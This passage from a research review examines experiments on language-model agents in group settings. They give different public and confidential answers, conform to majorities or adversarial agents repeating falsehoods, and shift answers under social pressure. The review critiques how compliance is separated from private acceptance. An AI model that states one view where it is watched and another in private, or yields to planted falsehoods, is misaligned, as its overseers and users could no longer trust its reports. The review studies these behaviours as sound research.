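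Some of the replies support the objection. In a persona-reinforcing version, Gemini 3.1 Pro's manager began a confidential reply with "Free from the potential career risk" of opposing the senior leader, then opposed the promotion. But that model's public and confidential labels matched in every turn of that version, so the manager had already taken that risk by opposing the promotion in public. The stronger partners also confided doubts, although the prompts put no comparable pressure on them to agree. Claude Opus 4.6's coalition chair privately conceded that its proposal was "weaker than I've made it sound publicly". Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues attribute such doubts to the chair's duty to advocate for the bill, but a promise of secrecy could produce them too.

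The researchers reply that they claim only a difference between two outputs. This is fair, and the finding is still useful. If an agent represents an organisation in a negotiation, its public recommendation has consequences whatever the model would have written elsewhere, and a recommendation that depends on who is watching should be checked. But with this reply the researchers give up the more interesting claim, that the agent held one opinion and stated another.

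A third call that mentions no audience would help show which of the two framings changes the agent's answer. Suppose the agent recommends delay publicly and submission confidentially. If it also recommends submission when the prompt doesn't say who will read the reply, then visibility to the partner changes the answer. If it recommends delay, then the promise of confidentiality changes it.

### Changing the wording and the order

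Researchers can also vary visibility without inviting a confession. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, had six models vote on whether to display apples or bananas in a room. The prompt gave the model a preference for one fruit and reported that other participants favoured the other. It then described the ballot either as named and visible to the group or as one that would not be disclosed. The researchers repeated each condition 120 times, swapped the fruits to cancel any general liking for one of them, and calculated

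conformity rate = votes for the others' choice / all votes

In the comparison with four other opinions, four of the six models conformed more when the vote was named. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more often when the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations. Because the model returned only a vote, it could not write a confession. The results suggest that visibility alone can affect a model's answer, though this prompt also used the word "private", as a label for the preference the researchers assigned.

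The same approach would work for the longer conversations. One version of the request could say only that the partner will not see the reply, another could call the reply confidential, and a third could ask for complete honesty. If the mismatch rate stayed the same across versions, the performance objection would be much weaker. If it rose with each stronger invitation to be candid, the invitation would account for part of the 39.9%.

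The four calls in a turn run in a fixed order, but shuffling them should make no difference because none of the replies enters the prompt for another. If shuffling did change the replies, the program would be leaking text from one call to the next. Order matters more across rounds because, from the second round on, a confidential call includes the agent's earlier public statements but none of its earlier confidential ones. An agent that has publicly conceded therefore has its concession in the transcript when prompted for its confidential opinion, and it may write something that contrasts with that concession.

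The first round is free of this problem because the weaker partner hasn't yet said anything. In the climate scenario, the mismatch rate was already elevated in that round, so the contrast with earlier statements cannot be the only cause. In the manuscript scenario, it started low and grew, which could reflect either mounting pressure or a growing record of public concessions. To tell these apart, researchers could take a transcript from the third round, replace the agent's public statements with neutral ones and repeat the confidential question. They could also ask the question both before and immediately after the public reply. If the answer changed only when the agent could see its latest concession, the concession would be affecting the private answer.

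### Private beliefs written into the prompt

Even with better wording, the confidential answer might not be the model's own. In two of the three scenarios, the prompt tells the weaker partner, a manager in one and a policy director in the other, that it would wait if the decision rested purely on the evidence. A confidential reply that recommends waiting may therefore just repeat the prompt. The manuscript scenario is less prone to this problem because it tells the junior academic to weigh speed against rigour.

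*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) assigns private beliefs to agents directly. It studies pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but follow it because each wrongly thinks the others accept it. The study covers 100 scenarios, from office attendance to wedding spending, with 20 agents in each. The prompt gives 16 agents a belief against the policy under discussion and four a belief in favour of it. It also gives the opponents signs that most people support the policy and tells them to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

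Each agent first answers a private question about what it "TRULY" thinks. Eight randomly chosen agents then speak in each of two public rounds. A program scores the statements from −1 to +1 by looking for words such as "harmful" or "reasonable", and the conformity rate is

conformity rate = opponents whose public statements score 0 or more / opponents scored

Across eight models, the conformity rate ranged from 64.2% for GPT-4o mini to 93.7% for Kimi-K2.7. These figures count neutral statements, which score 0, as conforming. This may not inflate them much, because human raters who checked GPT-4o mini's results agreed with 82% of the program's classifications and found more conformity than it did (70.1% against 57.8%). But the raters also had to classify each case as conforming or dissenting, with no neutral option, and YS did not repeat the check on the other models.

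After the two rounds, a new speaker voices serious concerns and asks whether anyone shares them. YS counts a cascade when public opposition then rises by more than 30 percentage points. Cascades occurred in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, in 26% or fewer with every other model, and never with Kimi. Four of the models also received stronger interventions.

| What the speaker claims | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi-K2.7 |
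|---|---|---|---|---|
| To have concerns | 14% | 48% | 9% | 0% |
| That several others privately agree | 10% | 64% | 47% | 0% |
| That an anonymous poll found 80% opposed | 8% | 25% | 36% | 0% |

For GPT-4o, the poll worked less well than the plain statement of concern, although it should have been the most effective because it told the opponents that they were the majority. YS suggests that agents respond more to social signals than to statistics. The figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents conform only because they misjudge the others' views.

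The agents' estimates of those views are also hard to interpret. Asked privately after the discussion, three models underestimated the share of opponents, which was 80%. Kimi's average estimate was 41.7%, yet only 0.1% of its agents reportedly estimated below 50%. These figures can't both be right, because an average that low requires many more estimates below 50%. YS links larger errors to greater conformity, but the evidence for this link is weak because it comes from only three models, one of which has an unreliable result.

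To test whether the agents were just following instructions, YS removed the signs of majority support and the instruction to fit in. Average conformity fell from about 85% to 72%. Llama's rate dropped from 92.1% to 52.4%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 79.0% to 89.3%. YS concludes that conformity comes from the interaction, not the prompt. That conclusion is too strong, because the rest of the prompt apparently stayed in place. It named the policy's backers in terms designed to make dissent risky, and it introduced the agent's opinion under the heading "YOUR PRIVATE BELIEF". A model could reasonably take that heading as a reason not to voice the opinion.

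The experiment shows how models act when a prompt gives a character an opinion and places the character in a social setting that discourages that opinion. This is useful to anyone who simulates groups of people with language models, because the choice of model could change the conclusion. The experiment cannot show that a model hides its own view, because the same model plays both opponents and supporters, and the private question before the discussion tests only whether an agent can report the opinion it has just received. To learn the model's own answer, researchers would have to ask for its opinion of the policy before assigning one.

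### Private judgments measured first

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) measured private judgments instead of assigning them. Four copies of a model each decided whether to proceed, block or seek further review in 480 cases from areas such as hiring and workplace safety. They first decided from the facts alone. In a separate condition, they made a public decision after also reading scripted comments from colleagues that hinted at a wrong choice without reporting a vote.

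All nine models became less accurate after the hints, by 12.7 to 47.8 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 77.6% of the time alone and 61.2% after the hints. With neutral comments its accuracy was 75.2%, so the extra text alone explains little of the drop. The agents also guessed what the others had privately decided. Gemini 3.5 Flash was wrong about the others' majority decision 77.1% of the time, even though the others were copies of the same model and its own first answer would usually have been a good guide.

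This design has a different weakness, because the private and public calls vary both what the agent has read and who will see its answer. A difference between the two answers could therefore come from compliance or from private acceptance, and the only way to distinguish them would be to ask the agent confidentially after it has read the comments.

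## Private answers to questions with a known answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can score both an agent's public answer and its private one, and see whether other agents made the private answer worse or only the public one. They can't do this when an agent supports a promotion in public and opposes it in private, because there is no known answer to score either reply against.

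Researchers can also choose a false answer that a model hardly ever gives on its own. If an agent gives that answer privately after others have argued for it, the discussion almost certainly changed its private answer. An agent that repeats the false answer publicly but still gives the true one privately has only complied.

### Ten agents and a repeated falsehood

Huang and colleagues paired each of 143 factual questions, drawn from three collections, with a false answer. For the question of who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, the true answer is John Wyndham, and the researchers took the false one, Muriel Spark, from a similar question. They kept only questions that a separate model often answered correctly and for which it gave the false answer in at most 5% of attempts. Before any discussion, the six models under test gave the false answer in 0.2% of their private replies.

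Ten copies of a model then discussed each question for 16 rounds. In different runs, zero, one or three of the ten were adversarial and kept repeating the false answer. The ordinary agents had a name, a character and an instruction to speak naturally, with no warning about the others. Each agent spoke once per round, in an order that changed every time. The main measure is

final false rate = ordinary agents privately giving the false answer after round 16 / all ordinary agents

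The rate averaged 0.6% with no adversarial agent, 44.8% with one and 60.5% with three. With three adversarial agents, it ranged from 27% to 81% across models and datasets.

Gaps in the models' knowledge explain only part of this. On one dataset, Tencent's HY3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both answered 85% of the questions correctly before the discussion. With three adversarial agents present, HY3 ended with the false answer on 25% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and GPT-OSS-120B did so on 80%.

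### What the agents said in the chat

With three adversarial agents, the ordinary agents' private answers were false in 51.6% of turns, but only 19.7% of their messages endorsed the false claim. These figures cover the turns after an agent had a chance to read the claim. The table groups the messages by the speaker's private answer.

| Message in the chat | Private answer true | Private answer false |
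|---|---|---|
| Rejects the false claim | 61.9% | 7.4% |
| Hedges, ignores the claim or is unrelated to it | 35.8% | 58.3% |
| Endorses the false claim | 2.3% | 34.3% |

Outright contradictions are rare in both columns. Agents that privately gave the true answer almost never endorsed the false one, so there was little compliance. Most of the gap comes from agents that gave a false answer in private and stated no clear position in public. In one conversation about the birthplace of the painter Jan van de Cappelle, an agent called Grace privately answered "Orchies" both before and after the second round. In the chat, Grace only wondered why so many of the others had heard it was Amsterdam, the correct answer.

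Agents privately gave the false answer 51.6% of the time but endorsed it in only 19.7% of messages. This gap overstates how much they hid, because agents with a true private answer also failed to voice it in more than a third of their turns. If agents with a false answer had voiced it as readily, about 34% of all messages would have endorsed the falsehood, leaving a gap of about 18 points. The ordinary vagueness of chat could therefore account for a little over half of the 32-point gap. An agent also has less reason to speak up when it agrees with what three others have just said than when it disagrees.

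### Matching messages to private answers

Huang and colleagues asked agents for private answers between rounds, but the agents took turns speaking within each round. An agent that spoke fourth had read three new messages since its last private answer, and six more followed before its next one. They matched each message with the private answer from the end of the same round. An agent that sincerely rejected the claim, then changed its mind after a later message, would therefore seem to have privately held the false answer when it spoke.

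First and last speakers avoid this problem because no message comes between the private answer before a round and the first speaker's turn, or between the last speaker's turn and the private answer after the round. First speakers had a false private answer in 50.7% of turns and endorsed the claim in 19.8%. For last speakers, the figures were 49.8% and 22.0%. Both sets of figures are close to those for all turns, so timing cannot account for the gap between private answers and endorsements.

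Some of the contradictions arose because agents changed their answers during a round. Agents that switched to the false answer during a round produced about an eighth of all turns with a false private answer, but about a third of those in which the agent also rejected the claim. Many of these agents presumably meant what they said and changed their answer afterwards.

The results also depend on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which labelled both the private answers and the chat messages. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, relabelled 200 of the private answers and agreed with 87.5% of the labels, after weighting to match the full set. Applying its judgments to all the answers would lower the final false rate from 60.5% to 57.8%. The researchers report no similar check for the chat messages, which are harder to label than a one-sentence answer. They note that the labels may miss implicit endorsements, which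 would make the gap look larger than it is.

### The agent's own view

In the private question, Huang and colleagues told agents to use both their knowledge and the group's discussion. An agent could reasonably have read this as a request to summarise the chat, so the researchers went back to the saved transcripts for 20 questions per model and dataset and asked the agents again in different words.

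| Question after the last round | False answers |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 58.8% |
| The answer the agent itself believes is correct | 53.1% |
| The same, with the agent's own messages anonymised | 53.9% |
| The answer the group mainly settled on | 61.5% |

When asked for their own view, agents repeated 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the correct answer in 9.1% of cases. Hiding which messages they had written made almost no difference, so they were not just trying to stay consistent with their earlier messages. Asking for the agent's own view helped much more with some models than others. It lowered Gemma 4's rate of false answers from 69.8% to 54.8%, but GPT-OSS-120B's only from 74.0% to 71.2%.

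Most of the false answers therefore count as private acceptance, at least while the conversation is still in the agent's prompt. Huang and colleagues also describe them as persistent, but the adversarial agents were still present in the final round. To test whether the false answers last, the researchers would have to silence the adversarial agents halfway through and keep questioning the other agents.

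Agents' public messages partly predicted changes in their private answers. Among first speakers that had privately held the true answer, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false claim had privately switched to it by the end of the round, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. Endorsing the claim may have helped change the agent's answer, or may have reflected that the agent was already wavering. To separate these explanations, researchers could write the public message for the agent and test whether its private answer changes to match.

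### PHANTOM-BENCH

The 480 cases in Sheshanarayana and colleagues' PHANTOM-BENCH also have correct answers. Four copies of a model decide each case under five conditions, which differ in what the agents read besides the facts. The table shows how often three of the nine models chose correctly.

| What the agent also reads | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (private decision) | 77.0% | 77.6% | 72.8% |
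| Comments hinting at a wrong decision (public decision) | 29.2% | 61.2% | 59.8% |
| Neutral comments | 72.8% | 75.2% | 57.2% |
| A statement that most others support the wrong decision | 26.1% | 65.5% | 34.6% |
| The hints and the others' private decisions | 77.1% | 78.2% | 56.1% |

The private-public gap in this benchmark is a drop in accuracy:

accuracy drop = share of private decisions that are correct − share of public decisions that are correct

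Qwen 2.5 7B had the largest drop in accuracy, at 47.8 points (77.0 − 29.2). In 47.3% of cases, at least three of its four copies were right alone and at most one was right after reading the hints. Llama 3.1 8B also became less accurate, but neutral comments reduced its accuracy slightly more than the hints did, so its drop is weak evidence of social influence.

The drop in accuracy is a net figure, so it can understate how many answers changed. Mistral Nemo's accuracy fell by 16.7 points, from 63.7% to 47.0%, but 34.4% of its decisions went from right to wrong, so another 17.7% must have gone from wrong to right.

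PHANTOM-BENCH doesn't collect a private decision after the hints, so it can't separate compliance from a real change of mind. Its public decision is also hardly public, because the prompt shows the case and the comments and asks for a decision without saying that anyone will see it. The word "public" appears only in the name of the answer field and in the description of the comments.

Many of the comments also contain reasons. In one case, a bank must decide on a $5 million transfer for a new client that moves money between cryptocurrency networks. The correct decision is to investigate further, but the comments lean towards approval. One points out that the client has supplied all the required documents, and another that unusual transactions are to be expected in such a new business. An agent that found these points convincing would approve the transfer even if its answer were private. Sheshanarayana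 and colleagues concede that their controls cannot fully separate social influence from persuasive content.

### Estimates of what the others think

The agents' guesses about their peers did not match the majority of the other three copies' private decisions in 55.6% (Qwen 2.5 7B) to 77.1% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) of cases.

These rates probably reflect the comments more than the agents' social understanding. The researchers wrote the comments to suggest the wrong decision and instructed agents in the prompt to base their guess only on those comments. The correct answers were the private decisions of the copies, which had not written the comments, so an agent that read the comments perceptively would often guess wrong.

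The errors also don't explain which models the hints misled most. Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest error rate but the largest drop in accuracy. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between error rate and accuracy drop is about −0.5, so models that misjudged their peers more often tended to lose less accuracy. Nine models are too few to establish a trend, but the correlation is the opposite of what we would expect if agents gave way because they misread the group.

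### What disclosure repairs

In the last condition, agents read the hints again, along with the private decisions of the other three. They still didn't see the correct answer. The measure of recovery covers only agents that had been right alone and wrong after the hints:

recovery rate = those that are right again after disclosure / all that went from right to wrong

The rate was 100% for Mistral Small and 99.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 62.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, whose overall accuracy fell after disclosure.

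After disclosure, the agents may be following the majority rather than voicing an original opinion they had kept to themselves. The decision after disclosure comes from a new call, which includes neither the agent's earlier private decision nor its public one. The agent sees three decisions, usually correct, which the prompt describes as the others' "true private decisions". Following the majority of them would be enough to bring its accuracy back to about the private level. Qwen 2.5 7B chose the wrong decision 61.0% of the time when the prompt said that most others supported it, so its near-perfect recovery could easily come from following a majority that was now usually correct.

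Disclosure is still useful in practice, because a system that records each agent's decision before discussion can easily show those decisions to the group. However, its effect may depend on who makes the disclosure. The claimed poll in YS's experiment worked better than a plain statement of concern in only one of four models, but those agents had only one speaker's claim that the poll had taken place, and most of them were also told to fit in. In PHANTOM-BENCH, the prompt presents the decisions as fact and gives the agent no reason to please anyone.

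### Asking again after the others have spoken

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the measurement that PHANTOM-BENCH lacks. In its main task, five agents on a hiring panel choose between two candidates by counting positive findings. A shared briefing lists three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also have private notes with one more finding for the weaker candidate and two more for the stronger, so they count four to three and wrongly choose the weaker candidate. A few have better notes and count five to four in favour of the stronger candidate. The group can find the right answer by sharing its notes.

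In each of three rounds, agents give a public recommendation and may share one note. A separate call with the same briefing, notes and recommendations then asks for a private answer that nobody on the panel will see. The researchers look at turns in which an agent's previous private answer differed from the majority's public one:

withholding rate = turns in which the agent publicly states the majority's answer / all such turns

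internalisation rate = turns in which its new private answer also matches the majority's / turns in which it publicly states the majority's answer

Suppose an agent initially disagrees with the majority in 100 turns, publicly sides with it in 40, and has also changed its private answer in 30 of those 40. Its withholding rate is 40% and its internalisation rate is 75%. In this report's terms, 30 of the turns are acceptance and ten are compliance. The name "withholding" is therefore somewhat misleading, because the agent had no dissent left to withhold in the 30 cases of acceptance.

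Rates of withholding and internalisation varied with the model and its instructions. GPT-4o mini often sided with the majority publicly while keeping its own answer in private. Models that reason before answering usually changed both answers. Replacing every public recommendation with the agent's private answer made discussion more helpful for GPT-4o mini, but it made little difference to three newer models, whose public and private answers already matched. Agents sided with the majority more often when prompted to value cohesion and less often when prompted to dissent honestly. Switching reasoning off had no consistent effect on withholding but tended to lower internalisation.

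In the researchers' mathematical model, the difference between compliance and acceptance decides whether a group can recover from an error. If almost everyone is wrong at first, a small minority with the right answer grows only when the withholding rate is below

critical rate = g / (g + a)

where a is the internalisation rate and g is the net rate at which agents that see dissent move from wrong answers to right ones. With g at 0.3, the critical rate is 0.75 if a is 0.1 but only 0.3 if a is 0.7. A group can thus tolerate a lot of compliance as long as its members privately keep the right answer, because they may still voice it later.

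Whether researchers find acceptance or compliance also depends on how they ask for the private answer. Mansuri and colleagues compared their separate call with a single reply that contained both a private and a public line. In the single reply, the private answer had often not yet moved to the majority, so turns that counted as acceptance with the separate call counted as compliance with the single reply. The team had avoided the single reply because they expected a model to keep its two answers consistent, which would have made compliance look like acceptance. Two labelled lines may instead lead the model to write two different answers. The single-reply prompt also reminds the agent of its previous answer, while the separate-call prompt in the hiring task does not. Without that reminder, an agent has less reason to stick to its earlier view.

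### Why the gaps point in opposite directions

When Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' agents gave different answers in public and in private, they usually agreed with a powerful colleague in public and disagreed in private. In Huang and colleagues' chats, agents whose answers differed usually gave a false answer in private that they did not endorse in public. Huang and colleagues relate their result to research on people in which majorities produce compliance and persistent minorities change private judgments. The adversarial agents in their chats were a minority of one or three in ten.

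Some evidence from language models supports the part of this explanation that concerns majorities. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the number of peers giving a wrong answer fell from six to three. Unanimity matters in people too. In Asch's experiments, a single ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that give in to a unanimous wrong majority still carry traces of their original premise in their internal activity, which is consistent with compliance.

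The half about minorities fits the results less well. Huang and colleagues also paired one adversarial agent with one ordinary agent, so neither was in a minority. The ordinary agent ended with the false answer in 45.6% of cases, compared with 39.3% in groups of ten on the same questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. On average, a single adversarial agent was thus about as effective without a majority to oppose, but models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B did much worse in pairs (83.3%) than in groups (45.9%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did much worse in groups (70.7%) than in pairs (46.7%).

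The agents in the larger groups didn't seem to see the false answer as a minority view either. With three adversarial agents present, 92.4% of the agents that gave the false answer as their own also said the group had settled on it. Huang and colleagues themselves interpret this as conformity to a perceived consensus, which fits poorly with an explanation based on minorities. An agent's chance of switching in a given round also rose from 9% when no other ordinary agent had privately adopted the false answer to 66% when at least five had. Some of this rise may only reflect difficult questions, on which many agents would have switched anyway.

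Other research on minorities also gives reason for caution. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a persistent biased minority influenced neutral agents, but they adopted its rhetoric more than its position. This is nearly the reverse of Huang and colleagues' result, in which the private answer moved more than the public text. According to a review cited by *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), a minority's influence on people depends on who the minority is, whom it addresses and what the issue is. Group size also cannot explain Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' result, since each of their conversations had only two agents.

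The models are not the main reason for the difference, since GPT-OSS-120B was used in three of the experiments. When it had a reason to agree with its colleague, its public and confidential recommendations differed in 12% to 13% of turns. In YS's groups, 91.9% of GPT-OSS-120B agents failed to voice the opposition that their prompt had assigned to them. In Huang and colleagues' chats, the model ended with more false private answers than any other. However, YS asked for private opinions only before the discussion, so it would have missed any agent that changed its private answer along with its public one.

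The format of the replies probably matters more. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues required one of two labels in both the public and private channels, so an agent that wanted to avoid a conflict in public had to state the other side's position. In Huang and colleagues' chats, an agent could avoid the issue by asking a question, but the private question called for an answer. This difference alone would tend to produce public compliance in the first study and false private answers that agents never voiced in the second.

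The private questions also differed in wording. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues promised confidentiality, which may invite an agent to disagree with what it has said publicly. Huang and colleagues' question didn't mention privacy, so the agent had no way of knowing that the other agents wouldn't see its reply. The gap in Huang and colleagues' results is therefore between what agents said in a chat and how they answered a direct question, and it doesn't show that agents hid their answers from an audience.

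Limited memory is a weaker explanation. Huang and colleagues' agents saw only the last five rounds, so they eventually lost sight of their early statements of the true answer while the adversarial agents kept repeating the false one. But agents had adopted about 80% of the final false answers by the fourth round, when they could still see every earlier round. The short memory may have made it harder for them to return to the true answer, but it can't have caused most of the initial change.

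The kind of pressure probably explains much of what remains. If several agents say that a painter was born in Orchies, their statements are evidence, even if weak, of where he was born, and an agent may reasonably give them some weight in private. A senior colleague's power over an agent's career is not evidence that a manuscript is ready, so it gives the agent a reason to agree only where the colleague can see. Deutsch and Gerard made the same distinction in people, between informational and normative influence. This distinction also fits Mansuri and colleagues' finding that public and private answers diverged mainly in GPT-4o mini and under the instruction to value cohesion.

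No study has varied these factors one at a time. The simplest experiment would repeat Huang and colleagues' chats with a required public vote at the end of each round. If agents with a false private answer also voted for it, the vagueness of chat would account for most of the hidden change. Researchers could then give the ordinary agents a reason to please the adversarial ones. If private answers stayed true while public votes became false, the kind of pressure would be the cause, because the same models would show the opposite gap on the same questions.

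## Token probabilities and agreement labels during debate

Without asking an agent how confident it is, researchers can record its current answer during a debate, have it label how far it agrees with the message it is answering and, if the model's provider allows it, read the probability the model assigns to each answer option. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, collected all three measures from the same debates.

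### Five layers of one debate

The debates covered 50 questions from international opinion surveys, none with a correct answer. One was whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Qian formed committees from three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, from three related OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol), or from Terra and two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. All three members took part in some debates, and only two in others.

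Each member first answered alone. On its turn in the debate, it wrote a reply, an agreement label, its current option and a paragraph stating its position in a single output. The program passed only the reply to the other members. Each turn had a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile one to stress-test every position, or no instruction about tone.

Qian analyses these debates in five layers:

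- Layer A is the label a member gives its own reply, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".
- Layer B is an outside model's judgment of how far the text of the reply agrees.
- Layer C is whether the member's option or position changes from one of its turns to the next.
- Layer D is the probability the model puts on its earlier option, and how strongly it endorses its earlier position.
- Layer E is whether the member's last option differs from its first.

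Under this design, a member's reply and its unshared option are unlikely to differ, because the model writes both in the same call and the prompt requires the option to be consistent with the reply. Mansuri and colleagues used separate calls in their main experiment for this reason. The five layers can show whether disagreement in a debate goes with changed answers, but they would probably miss a member that changes its position only in public.

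### Agreement labels

The tone of the instructions had a large effect on the labels. Depending on the committee, members reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. The table gives the figures for debates between two members.

| Committee | Strongly agree, friendly | Strongly agree, no tone | Strongly agree, hostile | Leaning disagree, hostile |
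|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Same family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 23.0% |
| Mixed families | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% |

Members agreed almost as often without a tone instruction as with a friendly one. Under hostile instructions, copies of one model mostly moved to qualified agreement, while members of mixed committees disagreed much more often. Only 9 of the 7,797 replies were labeled "strongly disagree".

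Each label describes how far a member agrees with the other member's message, not its answer to the survey question. In one debate about university education, Terra and Inkling both completely rejected the claim throughout. Under a hostile instruction, Terra criticised two of Inkling's reasons but labelled its reply "strongly agree" because it shared the conclusion. Inkling accepted both criticisms and labelled its reply "leaning agree". Counting the objections would wrongly suggest that the two members disagreed about the claim.

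Gemini 3.8 Flash, unrelated to any of the members, judged a sample of replies without seeing the labels or the tone instructions. It chose the same label as the member in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.85. It also rated 19% to 28% of the replies labelled "leaning agree" as strong agreement. Hostile instructions therefore changed what members wrote as well as how they labelled it, although some of the reservations in the labels barely showed in the text.

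### Changed answers

Members switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of two-member turns, but that includes many turns in which the other member had just agreed and given no reason to switch. Qian's figures imply that after a "leaning disagree" reply, members switched about 12% of the time in mixed committees and between a fifth and a quarter of the time in the other two types.

When a member labelled its reply to such a challenge "strongly agree", it switched options every time in the same-model and same-family committees and 55% of the time in the mixed ones. This link is close to true by definition, since a member that strongly agrees with an argument for another option has to switch to be consistent. When members of mixed committees strongly agreed but did not switch, the challenge may have concerned their reasons and not their option.

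Some switches also involve little change of opinion. Asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, Terra first chose "not a moral issue". Inkling argued that this answer could look evasive in a survey, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable". Terra had changed its reading of the question, while its moral view stayed much the same.

In Qian's study, a member's option at its last turn was the same as its initial one in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 changed its stated belief in more than half of Geng and colleagues' debates, but those debates covered questions on which models disagree, whereas Qian's members seem to have agreed from the start on many questions. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither gives a general rate at which debate changes answers.

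To ensure that members met opposition, Qian reran 300 turns from the mixed two-member debates and privately instructed one member to argue against the message it was answering. The other member's "leaning disagree" replies rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but that member changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates. Forced objections were apparently less effective than spontaneous ones, which preceded a switch about 12% of the time in the same committees. Members may object unprompted mainly when they have a good objection, or when either answer is easy to defend.

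### Why a stated option stays near certain

Qian could read token probabilities for Qwen and Inkling. Before a member's turn, the program sent the model the same discussion in a separate request, with reasoning switched off, and asked for a single option letter. It took the 20 most probable tokens, kept the option letters among them and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. For the option the member had chosen on its previous turn,

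change = probability before the current turn − probability before the previous turn

On average, this option's probability rose from 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling. Even after the other member had disagreed, the probability changed little, rising 3.0 points for Qwen and falling 1.3 points for Inkling.

The probabilities are high because the discussion already contains the member's own answer. When the models had seen only the question, Qwen gave the option it chose in its initial answer a probability of 45.9%, and Inkling gave its initial choice 77.7%. Once the discussion included those answers, the probabilities rose to 93.0% for Qwen and 98.7% for Inkling.

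Qian attributes the jump to having stated an answer, but there may be other causes. The members reasoned before choosing an option, while the probability readings allowed only a single letter, with no reasoning. The discussion therefore gave the model a conclusion it could not have worked out within that one letter. The discussion also included the other member's opening answer, which may have matched the model's own.

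*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports a related effect on models' answers. After receiving advice, models changed their initial answer 17.2% of the time when they could see it and 33.2% of the time when it was hidden.

A probability that depends on the agent's earlier statement is not independent evidence for that statement. If an agent argues for D and then puts 98% on D, the 98% partly reflects the argument it just made. Researchers could remove the agent's own messages from the transcript, leave in the other agent's arguments, and read the probabilities again. If D then fell to 60%, most of the apparent certainty would have come from the agent's own text.

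Percentage points also understate movement near the ceiling. A fall from 99% to 97% is only two points, but it cuts the odds from 99 to 1 to about 32 to 1. The reading also applies to a model that answers immediately, whereas these debaters normally reason first. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that the probability of the first answer letter is not the probability of the answer a model gives after reasoning.

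### The filler control

An agent's answer can shift simply because a researcher asks again or because the prompt has become longer. To separate the effect of an argument from these causes, Qian gave Qwen and Inkling two versions of each discussion. One ended with the other member's actual reply. The other ended with filler, a neutral sentence about the moderator noting the time, which the program repeated until it was about as long as the reply. Both versions then showed the model its own earlier position paragraph and asked how far it now agreed, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The measures are

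expected rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 7 × P(7)

effect of the argument = expected rating after the argument − expected rating after the filler

Suppose that after the filler a model assigns 80% probability to a rating of 7 and 20% to a rating of 6, so its expected rating is 6.8. If the argument reverses these two probabilities, the expected rating is 6.2 and the effect is −0.6.

When the other member had disagreed and Qwen disagreed in return, Qwen's expected rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. When both members strongly agreed, its rating was almost the same in the two versions (6.84 and 6.86). Extra length and repeated questioning affect both versions, so the drop under mutual disagreement must come from the content of the reply. Inkling's rating barely changed when both members disagreed, from 6.97 to 6.84.

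After the argument, Qwen still rated its agreement with its earlier paragraph near 6, which means "mostly agree". The rating covers the whole paragraph, including the reasons, so conceding one weak reason would be enough to lower it. That fits the option probabilities, which hardly changed.

The filler removes both the other member's reasons and its disagreement. A reply that said only "I disagree" might also lower the rating. Qian cites *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents that see only their peers' stances with agents that also see the reasoning. Adding a stance-only reply to the filler test would show how much of the drop depends on the reasons. The option probabilities have no filler control. Between two measurements of them, the other member adds a new argument and the measured member adds another reply, and these may shift the probabilities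 in opposite directions.

### Token probabilities by debate role

Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, look at the probability of every token in an argument instead of the probability of an answer. Two GPT-4o mini agents discussed student essays. The Constructor argued that an essay met a marking criterion, and the Auditor looked for weaknesses. Neither could give a mark, which was the job of a third agent. For each token, the researchers recorded

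log-probability = log P(token, given the prompt and all earlier tokens)

Values closer to zero indicate more predictable tokens. In both roles, the probabilities started high, dropped sharply within the first 50 tokens, levelled off, then became erratic near the end. While they were level, the Constructor's probabilities were about 0.05 higher than the Auditor's.

This is weak evidence that the Constructor was more confident in its case, since both agents were arguing an assigned side. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a critic has more lines of attack to choose from, which would make each word harder to predict even if the critic had no doubts about its conclusion.

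Another model, GPT-5-mini, graded the arguments and flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence or an agent breaking its role. Keramati and colleagues then tested how well measures based on token probabilities could identify the flagged arguments. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Meyer and colleagues also used for confidence reports. Here it is the probability that the measure correctly ranks a failed argument against a sound one. The AUROC was 0.634 for the Auditor and 0.804 for the Constructor.

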